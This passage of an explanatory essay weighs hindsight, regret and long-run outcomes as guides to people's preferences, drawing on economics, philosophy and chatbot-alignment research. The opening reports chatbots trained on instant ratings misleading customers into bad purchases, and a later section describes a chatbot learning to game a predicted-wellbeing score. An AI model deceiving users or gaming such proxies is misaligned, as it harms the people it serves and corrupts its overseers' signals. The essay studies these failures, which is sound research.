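This training used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, instead of people as the customer and rater. The model also simulated the outcomes in the main tests. The researchers then had 200 people each try one of two chatbots, both versions of the slightly newer Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. The researchers counted returns as regret.

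| | Instant ratings | Hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for purchases | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Before people learned the outcome, the two chatbots seemed equally good. A company that collected ratings only then would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that left far fewer people with regrets.

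This is strong evidence that instant ratings can reward deception, at least in a shop where the chatbot knows things that the customer doesn't. The models were much smaller than those behind leading chatbots, and a larger one might mislead people less often or more skilfully. Participants were also not shopping for themselves, so the researchers already knew what each "customer" wanted and could score every purchase exactly. With real users, a company would have to work out how much each person cares about the picture, the price and the time spent shopping, which is the hardest step in correcting a preference.

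The customers' mistake in this experiment was a false belief about a product, not present bias. Hindsight simulation might help with present bias too. If the office worker reads a simulation in which she eats the pizza and feels ill at four o'clock, she experiences neither the pleasure nor the harm as she reads. Her rating should then reflect the same preference she had on Monday, when she ordered the salad, so she would mark down a chatbot that recommended the pizza.

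That works only if the simulator can accurately predict how she will feel at four o'clock. For larger decisions, it would need to predict how people feel six months after leaving a job, or how children fare twenty years after moving house. Researchers have struggled to measure those effects even in randomised trials, and a language model trained on reports of the trials can't provide more information about the effects than the trials did.

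### Asking again after people have acted

Researchers can avoid simulation by waiting for the real outcome. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate the same chatbot conversation twice. It first asks after a conversation about a topic that may lead to a decision, such as travel, shopping or job applications. If the user later opens an email that closely matches the conversation, such as a hotel booking, BITE asks whether she would change her ratings.

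Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and they rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. Trust was the only quality with a statistically significant overall change. People changed their trust ratings 40 times, 32 of them downward.

One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and repeated it confidently to colleagues, until one told her that the policy no longer applied. Another followed a recipe that had seemed useful, but found parts of it so confusing that she turned to YouTube. Some participants gave higher ratings the second time. One who had discussed a school project raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers.

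The evidence that trust falls is thin. The researchers tested five qualities, and even if nothing had changed, five independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 23 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^5). All the ratings came from eight people, so one person who became more sceptical could have strongly influenced the result. The researchers call the findings exploratory and designed the study mainly to show that the system could collect such ratings.

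Using emails as a trigger may also bias the sample. A user who realises that a travel suggestion is bad may never book the trip, so she gets no confirmation email and is never asked to rate the advice again. The second ratings would then come mostly from people who liked the advice enough to act on it. A wait of 44 hours is also short. It is long enough to find out whether a recipe works, but most outcomes in the studies of smoking, schooling and saving took years to appear.

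BITE does not train a chatbot, and it does not treat either rating as the correct one. A company using the second ratings would have to decide how much weight to give them.

### Training for a later outcome

Anderson and colleagues propose that every company offer, as an option, at least one version of its chatbot trained for users' long-term wellbeing. To gather data for this training, the company would ask willing users days or weeks later about things like regret, progress towards their goals and satisfaction with life.

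They describe three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first is a score for each reply, based on qualities that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to see another person's point of view. The second comes from a program trained to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out. For the third, developers wait to find out which conversations ended in less regret or greater clarity, then train the chatbot to produce more like them.

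Predictions can show which reply helped, even if the real outcome arrives much later. Suppose a program puts the chance of a good outcome at 40 percent when a conversation starts, 30 percent after the chatbot's first reply and 60 percent after its second. A month later, the outcome turns out to be good, which counts as 1. The chatbot receives the change at each step as its reward:

First reply: 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1

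Second reply: 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3

Real outcome: 1 − 0.6 = +0.4

The total is 0.6, which is the real outcome minus the starting prediction of 0.4. The predictions made along the way cancel out, so the chatbot can't increase its total with replies that merely look promising. Anderson and colleagues note that this technique helps spread credit among replies but does not determine which outcome the chatbot should aim for.

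If the company never learns the real outcome, it has to reward the final prediction instead, and the chatbot can then exploit the program's mistakes. Suppose that in past conversations, users who said they felt clearer at the end had fewer regrets a month later. A chatbot in training might learn to get people to say they feel clearer, whether or not they have thought anything through. The prediction is a kind of surrogate, like the early employment records in Riverside. But unlike the Riverside programme, the chatbot is being changed to get a better prediction.

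### Tracing an outcome to a reply

A company that learns how its users are doing months later may still not know how much its chatbot contributed. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, point out that many other things affect users' lives over the same period. If the office worker is happier in June than in January, the cause could be the chatbot's advice, a new manager or the weather.

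A trial can separate the chatbot's effect from everything else, but small effects require many people. As a rule of thumb, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, a simple trial needs about 16/d² people in each of two groups. For an effect of 0.05, that is:

16 / 0.05² = 6,400 people per group

Suppose that effect is the sum of 20 chatbot behaviors, such as offering praise or asking follow-up questions, each contributing 0.0025. The trial would need 16 / 0.0025², or about 2.6 million people per group, to detect the effect of one behavior. Researchers could reduce the number of people needed by adjusting for earlier wellbeing, and could test several behaviors on the same people. A large company might have enough users for such a trial, but far fewer would keep answering questions about their lives.

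The British trial partly solved this problem by using a steering vector, which changed one kind of behaviour and left the rest of the model much the same, so any difference between the groups was probably due to relationship-seeking. But the researchers needed about 2,000 people and four weeks to study three features of the conversations, and they still could not have detected a very small effect on wellbeing.

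The results may also come too late to be useful. Denton and colleagues note that evidence about long-term effects usually appears after developers have built a model and seldom influences how they train the next one. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2026 on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, although OpenAI had released several newer models by then.

### Whose idea of wellbeing?

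Even if a company overcame these problems and could train a chatbot to improve its users' wellbeing, it would still have to decide what counts as wellbeing, and its answer could replace the user's own. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that standards of wellbeing vary between people and cultures. They think developers should state openly whose welfare they are trying to improve, over what period and by which values.

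Training a chatbot to improve users' emotional health could have bad results, even though the target looks reasonable. In the British trial, people who discussed politics had slightly better emotional health after a month than people who discussed their personal lives. A chatbot trained on this measure might therefore steer a woman who wants to talk about her divorce towards a debate about pensions. She might feel a little better at the end of the month, but she would not have had the conversation she wanted, and she may have had good reasons for wanting it.

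Anderson and colleagues respond to this objection by proposing that users choose the chatbot's role, such as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or change its role at any time. They admit that companies could still influence users through the default setting and their descriptions of the roles.

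Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice is enough, since most people in their study preferred the sycophantic version even after trying the others. But those people chose while discussing a personal problem, when agreement was probably most appealing. The researchers didn't ask them to choose in advance, for example by picking a version for the following month, and they might have answered differently if asked that way.

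Even a good advance choice may not last if people can reverse it immediately. The office worker might choose the coach on Sunday, then switch back to the concierge after an argument with her sister on Monday night because she wants to hear that she was right. The company could make her wait 20 minutes before switching, as some participants in the social media experiment had to do before extending their time limits. The wait would help if she only wanted agreement while she was angry, but it would be a nuisance if she was switching because the coach had given her bad advice.

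## Decisions that change the person who later judges them

Some decisions change both what a person knows and the standard they later use to judge the decision. In the simulated shop, only the customer's information changed. If she needed a television with 8K resolution before her purchase, she still needed that resolution afterward, so she used the same standard for both ratings.

*The Non-Identity Problem* (Parfit, 1984) describes a 14-year-old girl who chooses to have a child. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start in life, although his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Parfit thinks it would have been better to wait, and that she probably made things worse for herself too. But Parfit doesn't think she is irrational to have no regrets overall if she loves her son.

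A researcher who interviewed her at 34 would record that she was glad about her decision. If he treated her answer as a correction, he would conclude that girls who wait are making a mistake.

### Glad on either path

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when a person can infer that she should do something from the fact that she will be glad she did. The inference often works. When Harman was choosing between writing her paper and going to a movie, she knew she would be glad the next day if she wrote, and she took this as a good reason to write.

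The 14-year-old can reason in the same way. If she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad she had him, so she should conceive now. Her prediction is right, but if she waits until her twenties, she will love the child she has then and be glad she waited. The same reasoning therefore supports both having a child now and waiting. It also doesn't follow that both choices are reasonable, because she can already see that her life will go much better if she waits.

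Harman traces the error to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you won't be worse informed or a worse judge by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because the aim of belief is always truth, so you can treat your better-informed future self as an expert. But which preferences are reasonable also depends on whom you love. At 34, the mother has a reason to prefer a world with her son in it that she didn't have at 14, when she didn't yet love him.

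Asking which choice would later make a person more glad doesn't help her decide. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If Mary has the child, she will find the thought of life without him unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be only mildly glad that she was sensible. If she chose the option she would later be more glad about, she would have the child.

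Harman still counts gladness as evidence unless there is a specific reason to discount it, such as misleading information, attachment to someone, or being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last reason applies to a recruit who joins the army reserves, becomes tougher and more respectful of authority, and comes to value those traits. His satisfaction doesn't show that a friend who refused to join was wrong.

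Gladness seems more informative if people who take an option are glad and people who refuse it regret refusing. The hindsight answers in Levitt's study are closer to this, because he could compare people who made a change because of the coin with people who didn't make one. Harman's examples don't count against this kind of evidence, though she leaves open whether it could mislead.

An example from Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that it can. A diner must choose between two menus, each with a pill that changes her tastes before dessert. With invented numbers for how much she would enjoy each dessert, the menus are:

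| Menu | Enjoyment of lemon sorbet after the pill | Enjoyment of chocolate ice cream after the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Pill A, then lemon sorbet | 8 | 10 |
| Pill B, then chocolate ice cream | −10 | −8 |

On the first menu, she gets a dessert worth 8 to her but wishes she had chocolate. On the second, she gets one worth −8 but is glad she avoided the lemon. She would therefore regret the better menu and be glad of the worse one. Pettigrew concludes that she should compare how good each dessert would be for the person who eats it. That requires a common scale for her two possible future selves, and some philosophers doubt that one exists.

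### Women whom clinics turned away

The Turnaway Study followed people in the United States who had sought an abortion. *Perceived abortion stigma and psychological well-being over five years* reports that researchers recruited them between 2008 and 2010 at 30 clinics in 21 states. Each clinic accepted later pregnancies than any other within 150 miles. One group of 452 had an abortion within two weeks of the clinic's limit, and the clinics turned away another 231 who had passed it. A third group had abortions in the first three months of pregnancy. The researchers interviewed participants every six months for five years.

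Everyone in the study had wanted an abortion, and a few weeks' difference in timing determined who could have one. Comparing the first two groups therefore avoids much of the selection bias that would come from comparing women who chose an abortion with women who chose to give birth. Some may remain, because women who arrive later could differ in other ways.

According to the Guttmacher Institute, which researches reproductive health, 90 percent of women who had an abortion near the gestational limit felt relief a week later, and 41 percent felt regret. Among women who were turned away, 49 percent felt relief and 50 percent felt regret.

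Both positive and negative feelings about the abortion faded over the next five years. The Day's *Study*, a newspaper report on the findings, says the share of women with mainly negative feelings fell from 17 percent after a week to 6 percent after five years. By then, 84 percent had mainly positive feelings or none, according to UCSF's *Five Years After Abortion, Nearly All Women Say It Was Right Decision* (2020). In *Decision rightness and relief predominate over the years following an abortion*, Steinberg reports that 95 percent called the decision right at each interview. *Decision Rightness and Emotional Responses to Abortion in the United States* found that, over the first three years, women who had found the decision difficult were less likely to call it right.

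The researchers also surveyed 161 women who had been unable to get an abortion, and found that their feelings about the denial became less negative and more positive during pregnancy and after the birth. Women who placed the baby for adoption tended to feel worse about it. We would expect this if attachment to the child explains part of the change, though these women may have differed from the others in other ways. Biggs, Upadhyay and colleagues (2014), in *Does abortion reduce self-esteem and life satisfaction?*, found that women denied an abortion were initially less satisfied with life than those who obtained one.

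Critics dispute the figure of 95 percent. *The Effects of Abortion Decision Rightness and Decision Type on Women's Satisfaction* objects that participants could answer only yes or no, and that the question began "Given your situation", which may have made them think about their circumstances at the time. It also questions whether the participants were representative and says the researchers would not share their data. *Is relief the most common reaction to abortion?*, also by critics, reports a survey of women aged 41 to 45. Among the 409 who had had an abortion, negative emotions were stronger than relief overall. Relief was the main emotion only among the 30 percent who said that they had freely wanted the abortion and that it fitted their values. But some of the women were recalling feelings from many years earlier.

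The figures showing high rates of regret and near-universal agreement that the decision was right can both be accurate, although the critics also see a conflict between them. Corinne Rocca, who led the research on women's feelings, told The Day that a woman can feel regret and still think she decided correctly. Harman similarly distinguishes wishing you had acted differently from recognising that something about your choice was bad.

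The concern about recruitment is harder to answer. Women who were comfortable with their decision may have been more willing to sign up for five years of interviews, and more willing to continue. Suppose 100 women join such a study, 60 are still answering at the end, and 57 of those, or 95 percent, call the decision right. If the other 40 would all have disagreed, the true share among all 100 is 57 percent, and if they would all have agreed, it is 97 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but we can't determine where in that range the true share falls from the answers of those who remain.

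Even with no missing answers, acceptance could not show which group was better off. A researcher who looked only at women who had an abortion might conclude that having one was best for them, while another who looked only at women who gave birth and later accepted it might conclude that giving birth was best. The two groups also answered different questions, one about a decision they had made and the other about being refused an abortion. To compare the two paths, researchers need to measure the same outcomes in both groups, such as health, income and life satisfaction, and decide how much each matters.

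### Weighing earlier and later selves

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if a person can't know what it is like until she has it, and it changes what she cares about. Becoming a parent is a standard example. Paul argues that people can't decide in the usual way whether to have such an experience, because they don't know how much they would value the result.

One reply is to treat this as ordinary uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know how she would feel as a parent can estimate the chances from what other parents report, and long-run wellbeing studies could improve her estimate. Paul objects that a choice based on other people's experiences would not be authentically her own.

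Even a perfect forecast of a decision's results would not settle whether to judge them by the person's past, present or future values. Pettigrew had spent more than a decade deciding whether to adopt a child. He disliked the thought of having less time for his friends, but he had seen friends become parents and come to value time with their children more. He proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves. The person deciding should rely on her current beliefs about what will happen, but judge the results by a weighted average of all her selves' values.

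In one of his examples, Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and becoming a conservation officer. She thinks police work would require too much conformity, but she expects to value conformity more if she joins. Pettigrew gives the jobs these values:

| Job | Value to her past and present selves | Value to her future self in that job |
|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 |

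If w is the weight on her future self as a police officer, her other selves share the remaining weight of 1 − w. Police work is then worth:

2 × (1 − w) + 18 × w = 2 + 16w

Conservation work is worth 6 whatever the weights. Police work is worth more than that only when w is above 0.25. With w at 0.2, it is worth 5.2, and she should choose conservation. With w at 0.3, it is worth 6.8, and she should join the police.

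A researcher who judges Aneri's choice only by her satisfaction after ten years in the police is in effect setting the weight w to 1, while one who looks only at what she wanted when she applied is setting it to 0. Long-run data might help to estimate the 18, but they can't show what w should be.

Giving every self equal weight would make it too easy for people to abandon their values. Someone in an oppressive society might do better by learning to approve of the oppression than by reducing it, a result that Pettigrew finds monstrous. He suggests giving less weight to selves whose relevant values are further from the person's present ones. Selves distant in time may also get less weight, and past selves may deserve some weight if the present self has benefited from their sacrifices.

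On this view, the more a choice changes someone's values, the less their later approval counts in its favour. This is a sensible protection against brainwashing, but it would also discount the approval of someone who had become kinder or wiser, unless we have another way to tell good changes of values from bad ones.

### Three causes of a changed verdict

Suppose the office worker prefers the city but moves to a village because her employer relocates there. Five years later, she says she would choose the village. She may have discovered that it has an excellent choir and cheap houses. She may have got used to the long drive to the shops. Or she may have come to care more about gardening and less about her career.

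The case for a correction is strongest when the later verdict comes from new information. If she would have chosen the village from the start had she known about the choir, her later verdict reflects what she already wanted. But the information must be something she could in principle have learned beforehand. A verdict that depends on luck, like that of the households that regretted their savings plans after falling ill, doesn't show that the original decision was bad.

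Getting used to the drive supports a narrower correction. If she expected it to bother her for years and it bothered her for three months, she made the kind of forecasting error that Kahneman and Sugden describe. Knowing how soon she would get used to it might have changed her decision. But her contentment doesn't show that the village suits her better than the city, because she might have got used to the city's drawbacks too. Her ratings may also have risen only because she now uses the scale differently.

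If a person who preferred the city later comes to hold different values, the change doesn't by itself show that her original preference was mistaken, since she preferred the city by the standards she held then. Her later judgment has more support if she had wanted her values to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he cared a little more about frivolity. If he spends time with a light-hearted friend and later approves of the result, his earlier wish supports his later judgment.

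These causes can be hard to separate. Kanwal and Tran (2026) explain in *Constructive Alignment* that people often come to value an option more after choosing it. Psychologists first thought people did this to feel better about their choice. Later research found that it happens most when people start with weak or uncertain preferences, and that learning explains part of it. Preferences also change with age, so a researcher studying people who moved to a village would need to compare them with similar people who stayed in the city.

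Researchers could learn more by interviewing people before they choose. They could ask the office worker what she expects the village to be like, how she expects to feel there, and how much career success she would give up for more time outdoors. If she was wrong about the village but would still make the same trade-offs five years later, new information probably explains her later judgment. If she was right about the village but the drive bothers her less than she predicted, she has probably got used to it. If she would now make different trade-offs, her values have probably changed.

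They could then test each explanation. Telling people in the city about the choir and the house prices would show whether information alone makes them want to move. Offering the office worker free grocery delivery would help show whether she has come to enjoy the drive or has merely got used to it, in which case she should accept.

Attachment needs a different test, because a mother who is glad she had her son may be right about every fact. Researchers could ask what she would advise another 14-year-old to do. If she would tell the girl to wait, her gladness probably comes from loving her son rather than from learning that early motherhood is a good choice. If she would recommend having a child, she may have learned something useful, but her values may also have changed. Researchers would then need to know what she cared about at 14.

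## Whether the long-run verdict should overrule the choice

In the morning, the office worker decides to skip dessert at a restaurant that evening. When the waiter brings a chocolate cake, she has a slice, and the next day she mildly regrets it. Eating cake doesn't change her values the way having a child might, so new values can't explain her regret. She also knew what the cake would taste like and how she would feel afterwards. Her plan that morning and her regret the next day both conflict with her choice at the table.

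Suppose the cake brings pleasure worth 5 at dinner and harm worth 6 the next day, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1.

In the morning: 0.7 × (5 − 6) = −0.7, so she plans to skip it.

At dinner: 5 − 0.7 × 6 = +0.8, so she eats it.

By the long-run criterion: 5 − 6 = −1, so she should have skipped it.

Paternalism means overriding or steering someone's choice for her own good. A government that taxed the cake to protect her, or an app designer who hid it from the menu, would assume that her plan counts for more than her choice.

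### Siding with the plan

O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run criterion favours the plan. The best argument for it is that the cake tempts her only while it is in front of her. If she could decide now about every dessert next year, she would decide as though β were 1. The criterion therefore applies a standard that she would almost always choose for herself, except at dinner.

But a decision about how to handle future desserts is itself an advance choice. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference* that it has to be made before dinner, so it can't impartially settle whether advance choices are better than on-the-spot ones. Some people would trust a diner's morning plan because distance protects her from a lapse of self-control. Others would say that she can properly appreciate the cake only at the table, and that she was overthinking it in the morning.

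The β and δ model doesn't settle the matter either. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, describes six interpretations of the model that fit the same choices but have different implications for welfare. In one, people truly care less about each successive period by a factor of β, and anxiety about the future distorts their plans. The office worker's true preferences would then give the cake this value in the morning:

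0.7 × 5 − 0.7² × 6 = +0.56

On this interpretation, she was right to eat the cake and her plan was the mistake. Bernheim considers it arbitrary to defer to one of a person's conflicting objectives rather than another.

Bernheim (2016) later adds, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, that many cultures value living in the moment, and that people tend to regret having worked too hard. He wonders whether economists who favour the long-run criterion are successful workaholics who think everyone else should be like them. This is a little unfair, because setting β to 1 gives full weight to next year's family holidays as well as next year's salary. But he is right that the model gives no reason to trust the plan. He accepts that there is a reason in drug addiction, where evidence from neuroscience suggests that something has gone wrong in the brain, but he doesn't think it applies every time people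 reverse their plans.

### Leaving the dessert undecided

Bernheim and Rangel try to respect people's choices without deciding which of two conflicting choices is right. Under their rule, option x is better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. The office worker chose no cake in the morning and cake at dinner, so neither option counts as better. The table shows how the verdict changes with the size of the harm if only these two choices count.

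| Harm the next day | Morning choice | Choice at dinner | Bernheim and Rangel's rule | Long-run criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cake | Cake | Cake is better | Cake is better |
| 6 | No cake | Cake | Undecided | No cake is better |
| 8 | No cake | No cake | No cake is better | No cake is better |

The rule gives no verdict when the harm is between 5 and about 7.1 (5/0.7), the range in which present bias changes her choice. Its advantage is that it never overrules a choice the analyst has agreed to count. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other rule with this property would settle fewer cases.

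The rule becomes much less useful over long periods. When Bernheim and Rangel apply it to the full β and δ model, one plan beats another only if it still wins after we multiply its future benefits by β for each period of delay and its rival's by β only once. If a period is one day, β is 0.95 and δ is 1, a benefit that arrives in 30 days counts for 0.95^30, or about 21 percent of its value, in the first plan and 95 percent in the rival plan. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement saving.

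An analyst can settle more cases by discarding choices that were mistakes. Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as a mistake only if the person misunderstood her options and chooses differently when she understands them. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although they know the traffic comes from the right. We can ignore their apparent preference for stepping in front of a car. Similarly, we could discard the office worker's choice at dinner if the menu had listed the cake at 300 calories and it actually had 900.

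But she knew what she was eating. Her regret doesn't show that she misunderstood anything, since people can regret consequences they foresaw. By this definition, her choice at dinner still counts, and present bias alone is not a mistake.

Bernheim and Rangel also consider discarding decisions that people make in stages and keeping only those they make all at once. The best plan for someone dividing a budget over a lifetime is then the one she prefers at the start. This is close to the long-run criterion if the first period is short, so the criterion has some support that doesn't depend on calling β a bias. But this approach doesn't help with the cake, because the office worker could make that decision all at once in the morning or at dinner, and she would decide differently each time.

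### Asking how she feels

If the office worker's choices conflict, we might ask which option makes her happier. Bernheim's main objection to this is that people don't keep a running total of their wellbeing. At any moment, she may be enjoying the cake, worrying about money and looking forward to the weekend. She combines these feelings only when she has to make a choice or answer a question, and how she combines them depends on the question. She might say that the cake would make her happier but that she would be more satisfied if she resisted it, because resisting takes willpower. We can't learn from either answer how much weight to give happiness and satisfaction.

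The answer can also depend on when we ask, even if her values stay the same. At dinner she is enjoying the cake, but the next day she feels only the harm.

People may not report their feelings accurately, either. In pilot surveys by Bernheim and Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 out of 7, though respondents often rated past times that low. People who have had a colostomy, an operation that diverts waste into an external bag, report being about as happy as everyone else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse it. A researcher who relied on the happiness ratings would conclude that the operation had barely reduced their well-being.

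Choices can be just as inconsistent, as the cake example shows. Bernheim accepts this but still gives choices priority, because a person choosing for herself and a policymaker choosing on her behalf are both trying to pick what is best for her, while a survey respondent is only trying to answer a question. This is a good reason to prefer choices to ratings when the two conflict, but it doesn't help us decide between two conflicting choices. Treating ratings as evidence of what a properly informed person would choose doesn't help either, because the office worker was already informed.

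The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects both pleasure and actual preference as definitions of welfare. Pleasure leaves out other things that make a life go well, such as achieving something or knowing the truth about one's situation. Bernheim makes a similar point with an imaginary pill that gives people all the sensations of a two-week holiday and convinces them it really happened. He suspects many people would still choose the real holiday.

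Getting what we prefer doesn't always benefit us either, because we may have false beliefs or be acting for someone else's sake. If the office worker eats the cake only because her host spent all afternoon baking it, she does what she prefers, but she may be no better off. Hausman argues that a person's preferences are evidence of what is good for her when she is well informed, a good judge of what benefits her and concerned with her own interests.

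This explains why neither her choice nor her regret has automatic authority. But it also means we must know what is good for her before we can tell whether she is a good judge of it. Bernheim's practical reply to philosophical objections of this kind is that economists can use an imperfect idea of welfare as long as it captures important aspects of wellbeing and they can apply it.

### The inner rational agent

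Robert Sugden, who earlier wrote with Kahneman about experienced utility, thinks that most attempts to correct choices rest on a fiction. As Thoma (2021) describes his argument in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, economists who correct for biases imagine an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They claim to give people what this inner agent wants.

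Sugden doubts that there is any such agent. Suppose the office worker takes the cake when it is at eye level and the fruit when the fruit is there instead. Psychologists can explain both choices by what caught her attention, without assuming she has a hidden ranking of desserts. Even a perfectly rational person might choose differently on the two occasions, because she cares about taste, health and cost, and there may be no single correct way to balance them.

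Sugden would therefore rank people's opportunities instead of the desserts. If the restaurant adds fruit to the menu and keeps the cake, the office worker has more opportunity, which counts as an improvement whatever she orders. If it replaces the cake with fruit, his criterion doesn't rank the two menus, because neither contains everything on the other. He thinks economists should address their recommendations to citizens rather than to a government that manages those citizens, and that each citizen can see that more options are in her interest.

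This view is appealing because nobody has to decide which version of the office worker is the real one. But she might pay to keep the cake away from her table, and Sugden's criterion would still count its arrival as a gain. We could respect her wish by letting her order "no dessert" in advance, which adds an option. That wouldn't help someone who never uses the option because she wrongly expects to resist the cake.

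Thoma agrees with much of Sugden's criticism. If economists mean that people already have consistent preferences in their heads, the claim is psychologically unrealistic. If they mean the preferences people would have under ideal conditions, those may have little to do with what people want now. Someone who knew everything might have no wish to read or learn, but we can't infer from that whether she should read today.

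However, Thoma thinks that Bernheim and Rangel's rule survives if we start from people's desires about features of the options rather than from a complete ranking. The office worker wants her food to be tasty and healthy. Each time she chooses, she combines these desires, and we should presume that the way she does so is acceptable unless there is strong evidence of a mistake. If she always chooses the same option, it probably serves her desires better. If her choices conflict, her desires may be too imprecise to favour either option, or we may not have enough evidence to tell. Either way, the rule leaves the case undecided, without assuming that she has an inner rational agent.

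This is a convincing reply to Sugden, but accepting it means giving up most of what the long-run criterion was meant to provide. On Thoma's account, an economist should correct the office worker's choice if she misread the menu, but not merely because she mildly regrets it.

Thoma also remains worried about means paternalism, which helps people achieve their existing goals when they are likely to choose the wrong means, as in correcting the misread menu. Ends paternalism would replace the goals themselves. But if we defer to people's choices out of respect for their autonomy, even when they are wrong about what is good for them, it isn't obvious why we should stop deferring when they are wrong about how to get it.

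### A presumption in favour of choice

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar known for his work on nudges, thinks outsiders should presume that each person is the best judge of her own wellbeing if she has adequate information and is sufficiently free of behavioural biases. Like John Stuart Mill, he thinks people usually know more about their own lives than officials do. But evidence can rebut the presumption. If a choice leads to serious illness or an early death and brings far too little in return on any plausible account of welfare, a government may be justified in intervening.

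Bernheim objects to overruling what he calls direct judgements, which are about things people want for their own sake. He would question only indirect judgements, which are about how to get those things. Sunstein replies that this protects very few choices in practice. The office worker may want the cake because she thinks it will taste good, and want something that tastes good because she wants a pleasant evening. The more broadly we describe what she really wants, the more of her choices become indirect judgements that an outsider could question.

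Like Hausman, Sunstein rejects happiness as the sole standard. He hopes that people who disagree about what welfare is can still agree on his presumption.

For the office worker, the result depends on what counts as a bias. Sunstein lists present bias as one and recommends relying on long-run choices instead of present-biased ones, which favours her plan. This recommendation assumes an answer to the question Bernheim left open. His call for humility matters more here, because a slice of cake does far too little harm to justify a ban. A calorie label or a reminder of her plan would leave her free to eat it.

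Another approach is to ask which choice follows from her values, meaning the standards she endorses when she reflects on how she wants to live, rather than from a passing impulse. If she values her health and has already had dessert four times this week, her plan may express her values better. If she values relaxed evenings with friends, eating the cake may. This approach gives her reasons more weight than the time at which she chose, so it doesn't automatically favour the plan or the regret. But values can be vague, and she could sincerely endorse both health and relaxed evenings without having a view about this slice of cake.

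### Is it irrational to favour the near future?

The long-run criterion would be easier to defend if caring less about later harm were irrational. Philosophers call this near bias, a preference for having good things sooner, or bad things later, simply because of when they happen. Near bias doesn't always lead people to reverse their plans. Someone who discounts every day of delay at the same rate is near-biased but would make the same choice in advance as at the time.

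The philosopher Meghan Sullivan argues that near bias is irrational because the date of a pain is no reason to care less about it, and because people who act on near bias accept worse lives overall. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future suffering unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and most people agree that something is wrong with him. Sullivan thinks preferring to suffer later is similarly arbitrary.

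Defenders of near bias reply that rationality doesn't require us to care a particular amount about each part of our lives. Parfit also suggested that a person might reasonably care less about a distant future self who will share few of her memories and aims. That could justify some discounting of old age, but it does little to justify the office worker's discounting. She will be almost the same person tomorrow, yet β reduces the weight she gives tomorrow's harm by 30 percent.

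Whether near bias lowers wellbeing depends on what wellbeing is. If it is the sum of good and bad moments, all counted equally, someone who accepts a harm of 6 in the morning for a pleasure of 5 at dinner loses 1. If it consists of getting what one wants, the answer depends on whether we count what she wanted at dinner or what she wanted in the morning. The arithmetic therefore can't persuade someone who doubts that moments should count equally.

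Resisting may also be unpleasant. If the effort of refusing the cake would have felt as bad as losing 2, refusing was worth −2 and eating −1. She would then have been right to eat it even by the long-run criterion, though better off if the waiter had never brought it. Her mild regret the next day would not reflect this, because she would remember the cake but would never have felt the effort of refusing it.

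### When the evidence comes apart

The office worker has eaten many desserts, so her choices, her regret and what she says she wants are all based on experience. Armstrong points out that these three kinds of evidence may diverge in unfamiliar situations. Suppose she has a chatbot companion for ten years. She might say beforehand that she would hate to depend on one, then choose to talk to it every night and never regret it. Someone who defined her preferences by her regrets would approve, and someone who defined them by her stated wishes would not, even though the two definitions might have agreed in almost every case they had tested.

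Tan Zhi-Xuan and co-authors propose that AI developers stop treating preferences as the final target. They argue that people's preferences come from values and reasons that a single ranking can't fully represent. Instead, an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role and that the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. A human waiter already works under standards like these. He should describe the cake honestly, bring it if a customer orders it, and stop coming back with it once she has asked him to.

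An AI system that recommends food could follow the same standards without working out whether her plan or her appetite shows what she wants. But if she asks the system in the morning to refuse her dessert orders, then orders the cake at dinner, the people who set the standards would still have to decide which instruction it should follow. They could decide openly and give her a say in the rule, whereas a developer who trained the system on her clicks or her regrets would have made that decision for her.
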